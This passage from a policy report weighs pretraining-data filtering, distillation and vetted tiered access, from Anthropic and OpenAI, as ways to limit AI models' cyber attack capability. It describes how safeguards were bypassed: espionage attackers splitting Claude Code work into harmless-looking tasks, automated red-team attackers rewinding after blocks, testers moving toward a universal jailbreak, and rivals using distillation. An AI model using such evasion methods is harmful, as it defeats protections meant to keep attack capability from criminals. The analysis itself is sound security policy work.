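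A could rise in two ways even without new unfiltered base models. Developers can keep training old ones, and Z.ai's two months of work on an unchanged base suggest that this can still bring gains. They can also distil knowledge from closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. A plausible reason is that American companies block many requests for exploits, so their models' answers contain little of that skill for another model to learn. If so, filtering the closed models would leave even less of it to distil. Both the explanation and the prediction are inferences, and nobody has measured how much of any open model's attack skill came from distillation.

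### One developer or several

Filtering by one developer can have a very different result from filtering by all of them. The next table uses three invented developers, X, Y and Z, whose unfiltered open models would score 80, 78 and 70. Filtering lowers each score by 15 points, even after an attacker retrains the model.

| Who filters | Best model left for attackers | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | X, unfiltered: 80 | 0 |
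| X alone | Y, unfiltered: 78 | 2 |
| Y alone | X, unfiltered: 80 | 0 |
| X and Y | Z, unfiltered: 70 | 10 |
| X, Y and Z | X, filtered and retrained: 65 | 15 |

Developer Y achieves nothing by filtering alone, yet ends up with a model that is worse at security work. Even X, which has the strongest model, achieves almost nothing alone. If all three filter, they deny attackers 15 points, although the benefits of each acting alone add up to only 2. Fishing limits pose a similar collective action problem, since each party's restraint achieves little unless the others hold back too.

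A developer with a weak model can ignore the arrangement without doing much harm. If Z's model scored 60 instead of 70, Z's filtering would make no difference, because attackers would get 65 from X anyway. An agreement would need to include only the few developers whose unfiltered models score higher than what attackers can get by retraining filtered ones.

In late 2026, some of those few have reasons not to join. Z.ai used its security scores as a selling point, and Baptista and Chen report its view that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than to the customers of a few closed-model companies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, makes a similar case. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions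 more.

The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls that argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders; a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Neither position contradicts the formula. Delangue's argument is about the value of the same capability to defenders, which the formula omits, and filtering would remove that capability for both attackers and defenders. The weights of GLM-5.2 could help Hugging Face only because Z.ai had not filtered out the attack knowledge.

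### Who can reach the best alternative

A also depends on the attacker. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes in the compressed form that CAISI tested, nearly ninety times as much as PrivEsc-LLM. Few individuals own computers that can run it, though anyone can rent a server or pay a hosting company.

Paying to use an open model is cheap. AISI estimates that a long attempt at the simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Getting a capable model to produce working attacks costs more, as an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3 shows.

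Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model exploited the gap between Mozilla publishing the code for a fix and Firefox users receiving it. The model studied the published fixes and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla and Mozilla has fixed.

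The $1,000 cost of an attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. They spent a similar sum on Chrome without success, though they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models. They had set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers could spend $100,000 on experiments.

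The effective value of A may therefore be well below the best published score for weaker attackers, and a filter could deny them something that it would not deny a government agency. This protection is fragile because once someone works out a set-up and shares it, others can skip most of the preparation. None of the hosting companies that Ament and colleagues used, including Z.ai, blocked their work, which they had framed as a security exercise.

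Open specialized models matter most to someone who wants to work on a personal computer, without an account that a company could close. For that person, A is a model of a few billion weights, perhaps one trained for a single task. Filtering small open base models could also have made a difference here, if developers had started before 2024. The small models now in circulation would remain usable even if developers started filtering now, though they will fall further behind new ones each year.

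### What attackers use

Evidence from actual crimes shows that criminals are interested in specialized and uncensored models but face obstacles to using them. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the company that makes Foundation-Sec, reports that WhiteRabbitNeo is popular among cybercriminals and will write attack tools and phishing messages. Talos also found uncensored models offered in criminal forums and a market for paid services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. It gives no figures for how many people use any of them.

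Talos tried to buy access to FraudGPT. After long negotiations, the seller supplied a login that did not work, then demanded cryptocurrency for a program to get past the login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and other buyers had lost money in the same way. According to Talos, many criminals instead use legitimate commercial models and try to bypass their refusals with prompts, because of fraud among sellers and the computing power that larger uncensored models need. Criminals who download models also risk malware, which some model files on Hugging Face contain.

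Criminals mostly ask language models for ordinary help. Talos compared the features that criminal services advertise with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, and found that the main uses in both were programming, writing and research. Filtering out attack knowledge would do little to stop a model from writing a convincing fake invoice. It would also do little to reduce WhiteRabbitNeo's appeal, which probably comes from its willingness to answer, since its second version did no better than Llama 3.1 on knowledge tests.

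More skilled attackers seem to care most about how capable the model is. Anthropic describes an espionage campaign in which the attackers built their system around Claude Code, its programming agent. Human operators chose the targets and reviewed progress at certain points, and the system did much of the rest. To get past Claude's refusals, the attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and hid the overall purpose. They could have avoided this step by using an uncensored model, so they presumably chose Claude because it was better at the work.

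Reported cases will overstate the share of attacks that use closed models. Anthropic can see misuse of its own models, and a company that hosts a forum can see what its members post, but nobody receives a record when a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private machine. An attacker who once had to trick a closed model can now use GLM-5.3, an open model that is nearly as strong as Mythos Preview and has safeguards that fail most of the time. It is reasonable to expect some attackers to switch, but the evidence above either predates GLM-5.3's release or does not cover real attacks.

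It is also uncertain how much harm follows from a higher A. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview and that little had changed in the weeks after its release. Critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in a wave that some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert points out that a criminal using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to lure victims to a prepared website, so finding the exploit is only one stage of an attack.

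More disclosures do not necessarily mean more attacks, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. If Lambert is right that open models mostly speed up existing trends, then denying attackers 15 points of capability would prevent less harm than one would expect from the score, and denying them 2 points would prevent almost none.

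## Can attack capability be kept for vetted defenders?

Filtering could deny attackers the most when applied to the strongest closed model, because no open model is yet as good. A closed model's developer can also choose who uses it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. They give the public a general model that blocks some security work, and give vetted defenders a more capable or more permissive version.

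The public and defenders' versions of a model can differ in their weights or only in the rules around them. If only the rules differ, the public model has the same attack skill as the defenders' model, and anyone who gets past the rules can use that skill. Both companies have relied mainly on rules, although Anthropic also tried to weaken the attack skill of one public model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7

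Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers with little human guidance. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and its terms limit them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require these restrictions.

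About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. It wrote in the announcement that the model was weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview and that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Reducing a capability differentially means lowering it while changing the model's other abilities as little as possible. Anthropic has not disclosed the method. It could have removed documents about hacking before pretraining, left hacking exercises out of later training, or trained the finished model to do worse at them. Only the first would be pretraining data filtering.

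Published scores allow a rough check. Most of the figures in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. The scores for Opus 4.6 come from the Mythos Preview card and the Opus 4.7 card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. In the Firefox test, a model receives crashes from an old version of the browser, without some of its normal protections, and must turn one into an exploit that copies a secret. The models' safeguards are off except in the last column.

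| Model | CyberGym | Full Firefox exploits | ExploitBench (out of 16) | CyberGym, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 67% or 74% | 0.8% | – | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 1.2% | 3.66 | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 8.8% | 5.45 | 1.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 70.8% | 9.90 | – |

The reduction is hard to see in a comparison with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that model's CyberGym score as 67% in the Mythos Preview card and 74% in the Opus 4.7 card, so Opus 4.7 scored either six points higher or one point lower. Both models solved 96% of the Cybench exercises, which leaves little room for a difference. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 made partial progress in 22.8% of attempts. Opus 4.7 did so more often, in 45.2% of attempts according to Mowshowitz and 35.2% according to the Opus 4.8 card.

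According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 was a notably better programmer than Opus 4.6, so one might have expected its security scores to rise more than they did. This shortfall is the best sign that the effort had some effect. But Anthropic has not published scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without that effort, which would settle the matter. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview does not show that the effort worked, because Mythos Preview is stronger in general and Opus 4.6 trailed it by just as much on full Firefox exploits.

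The safeguards had a far larger effect than any difference visible in the model weights. Anthropic's classifiers use the model's internal activity to sort risky security work into three kinds. By default, they block work that is nearly always harmful, such as writing computer worms, and high-risk work that is sometimes legitimate, such as writing exploits. They allow work that is usually harmless, such as looking for flaws. With the safeguards on, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both scored zero in the Firefox test. Security professionals can apply for exemptions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which opened with Opus 4.7.

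### One model under two names

In June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Vetted partners get Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, while everyone else gets Fable 5, which has additional classifiers. When these detect a request related to cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic uses the same arrangement for biology, chemistry and suspected attempts to distil the model. In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any such switch.

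Anthropic tested the classifiers with an automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker directed the tested model through realistic offensive tasks for up to 400 turns, and could split a task into small steps or rewind the conversation after a block. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that the attacker completed most tasks with Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. Some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so the 5% may not matter much.

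Human testers had a little more success. Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's, but took five days to adapt the method to the launch version. In a short test, Britain's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which lets a user work as if the safeguards were absent. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

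The classifiers also stop harmless work. Anthropic admits that it made them stricter than ideal so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and it loosened them for Claude Opus 5 in July. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, anyone may now use it to look for flaws in source code, because this helps programmers write safer software. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which software reaches users, because people who search there are more often attackers without access to the source code.

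Later releases keep the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, and vetted security teams can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

### Attack skill without security training

Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, which makes it a useful test of how much attack skill comes with general ability. With safeguards off, it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

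| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model searches up-to-date open-source programs for flaws without any hints. In AISI's test on a simulated company network, an early version of Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, similar to the Mythos models.

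A developer therefore can't keep attack skill out of a strong general model just by skipping security practice. Skipping it may have made Opus 5 worse at writing exploits, but Mythos 5 belongs to a more capable class of model, so part of the gap between them would probably exist anyway. Opus 5 also doesn't show what a filter would do, because Anthropic describes only general data-cleaning methods, such as removing duplicates and classifying documents, and doesn't say whether it removed any text about attacks.

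General models can also overtake restricted ones within a few months. On CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted users, scored 61.7%. The public can use Opus 5.5, so its safeguards are the only barrier to ordinary users using this capability for attacks.

### OpenAI's more permissive models

OpenAI's system relies on identity checks. The company opened the programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its strongest model for security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals verify their identity through ChatGPT, and companies ask an OpenAI representative to approve a team. Approved users get fewer refusals, and those who also prove that they work in cyber defence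 can request further access.

GPT-5.4-Cyber was the first model for that further level. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that the model refuses less often and helps with binary reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Analysts need this to study malware, which seldom comes with source code.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, which OpenAI recommends for most security work. A smaller group that passes stronger verification can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for tasks such as penetration testing.

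OpenAI illustrates the access levels with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. A user asks for a working exploit to check that a fix is effective. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a version scanner or detection rules instead. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit along with a vulnerable test server. When the user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a program for attacking the site and tries it on the test server.

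OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly "to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and did not intend a significant increase in capability over GPT-5.5. It warns that the Cyber version may not do better on every security test. The model thus resembles WhiteRabbitNeo more than RedSage or Foundation-Sec, whose makers added security text to the training data. GPT-5.5 itself therefore has about the same attack skill, so a criminal who gets around its standard safeguards does not need a false identity to obtain the Cyber version.

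OpenAI's later models seem to add capability as well. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports a June update. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it was delaying its next general model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. According to *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model*, OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into Blue and Red tiers and recommends Blue for most defenders.

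GPT-6 Cyber, from November, is the latest model in the series. Anthropic lists scores of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, but the two models attempted different tasks, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

### Pairing a filtered model with a specialist

A developer could separate the two versions more thoroughly by giving them different knowledge. It would filter attack text out of the general model's pretraining data, then train a copy of that model on the removed text and offer the copy only to vetted defenders. None of the companies described here has released such a pair of models.

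The extra training would be cheap compared with pretraining. If security text makes up 0.6% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, as RedSage's classifier suggests for web text, the developer would set aside about 90 billion tokens. RedSage's 11.7 billion tokens cost an estimated $1,700 to $6,800 for one pass through an 8-billion-weight model, so the removed text would cost:

90 ÷ 11.7 × $1,700 ≈ $13,000, and up to 90 ÷ 11.7 × $6,800 ≈ $52,000

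The cost grows with model size but would stay at roughly 0.6% of the cost of pretraining. A broader filter would raise that share accordingly. It is unknown whether one late pass would fully restore the lost knowledge. The filtered biology models recovered only partly, but they were given proportionally far less text.

A general model with attack knowledge filtered out, paired with a specialized model for vetted defenders, would have two main advantages over one model with two sets of rules. A user who got past the general model's safeguards would find less attack knowledge, and the weights containing that knowledge would run in fewer places, for fewer people. Anthropic serves its public models through its own service and three large cloud companies, so the weights a restricted model shares with a public one can currently be in all of those places.

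Fable 5 already has much of what this would require. Its classifiers detect security requests and route them to another model, currently a weaker one. If a filtered general model were paired with a security specialist, the same classifiers could route verified defenders' requests to the specialist, giving them access to the attack knowledge filtered out of the general model.

Opus 5 is the main reason to doubt that filtering would work as well as it sounds. A model that writes excellent code and reasons well may find flaws without much training on attacks, so a filter could keep attack techniques out of its training and still leave much of the skill. PrivEsc-LLM had trouble with an unfamiliar weakness, which suggests that filtering could work better, but that model was tiny, so the result is weak evidence about what a much larger one could work out on its own.

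The filter would also hurt people who never apply for access to the specialist model. Anthropic lets everyone search source code for flaws because ordinary programmers introduce most of the flaws and can fix them early. Removing security text would probably make the general model worse at this, and most programmers wouldn't think of themselves as defenders who need vetting. Rules are also easier to correct than filtering. Anthropic could loosen a rule for Opus 5 between releases, while a developer that filtered too much would have to train the model further or wait for its next pretraining run.

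Releasing a filtered public model alongside a specialist model for vetted defenders makes the most sense when the filter removes only narrow material, such as finished exploits and instructions for evading security software, which few programmers would miss. Filtering out all security text would remove too much knowledge from the public model, and only users who pass the checks would regain it through the specialist model.

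### Small teams and independent testers

However a developer separates the versions, it has to decide who counts as a defender, as Google does with Sec-Gemini and its newer models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this decision as a new centre of power. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now access to models matters too.

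Large organizations got access first, through Project Glasswing, which began with a small group and later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. For Opus 5, Anthropic lets any verified defender apply for permission to research flaws, but only enterprise customers can apply to do penetration testing. A freelance tester therefore gets less access than a company's security department, despite having the most obvious use for a model that writes exploits.

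Both companies have since widened access. Liu writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that vetted individuals as well as organizations can apply for the permissive version. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

Small organizations can also benefit without being vetted themselves. OpenAI lets approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products they sell. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which a scanning product runs Mythos 5 in the background and gives customers a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never interact with the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic argues that direct access carries most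 of the risk, because it lets a user steer the model.

This works well for a hospital or a small software firm, which wants its flaws repaired. It does little for an independent tester, who often has to show a client that a flaw is exploitable and so still has a reason to download an uncensored open model.

Checking a user's identity also doesn't establish that a penetration test is legal, because that depends on whether the target's owner has agreed to it. OpenAI says wider access will require more confidence about which systems a user targets and whether the work has permission. Attackers also have reason to steal approved accounts, so OpenAI requires individual users of its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant login methods.

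### Isolated networks and sudden loss of access

Some defenders could pass every check and still be unable to use these services. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* points out that much security work takes place on classified networks, on "air-gapped" networks with no outside connection, or under contracts that forbid such a connection. Defenders doing this work cannot use a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

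*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* also warns that because testers' prompts reveal so much about their targets, a few AI companies accumulate details of many organizations' weaknesses, and a single breach could expose them all. Alias Robotics promotes privately hosted models as the remedy, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the risk is real. Anthropic by default keeps all traffic to Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. It plans a version in which the records stay on the customer's own systems while automated monitoring runs on them. That would help with confidentiality, but would not by itself make the model usable on a network with no outside connection.

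A defender who relies on a remote model can also lose access suddenly. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both because of a US government export-control directive. It later restored Mythos 5 for some US organizations with the government's approval. An organization running a model from weights on its own machines would have kept its access.

Developers could meet both objections by installing the specialist on the customer's premises, as Kindo offers to do with DeepHat v2. But every installation adds a place where someone could steal the weights, and the developer can see much less of how people use the model. A smaller, weaker specialist would limit the damage from a theft, and may be enough for reading logs and reports, which is much of the work on such networks. To find unknown flaws, the defender could send the relevant source code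 to a stronger model outside the network, if the rules allow it.

### Leaked and copied specialists

Theft of the weights would end the separation, because the identity checks and classifiers remain on the developer's servers. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a thief who took the public model's weights would also have the restricted model. With a filtered general model and a separate specialist, the developer would need to guard only the specialist's weights and the removed text to protect the attack capability, since anyone could use that text to retrain the filtered model.

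A rival can also copy a model's skill by distilling it, without stealing anything, so Fable 5's classifiers check for distillation attempts. Products that return only repairs give a rival less to learn from than a conversation would. But a repair still shows where the flaw was, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment demonstrated.

Anthropic describes Project Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models reach the public or criminals, not as a permanent restriction. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to everyone, behind classifiers, after only two months, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview after about five months.

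By that standard, a leak does less harm the later it happens. Mythos 5.2 scored 14.6 points higher than Mythos 5.1 on CyScenarioBench, so a stolen specialized model soon falls behind the version that defenders use. However, an old model would still work against flaws that defenders found during the months of restricted access but that their customers never patched.
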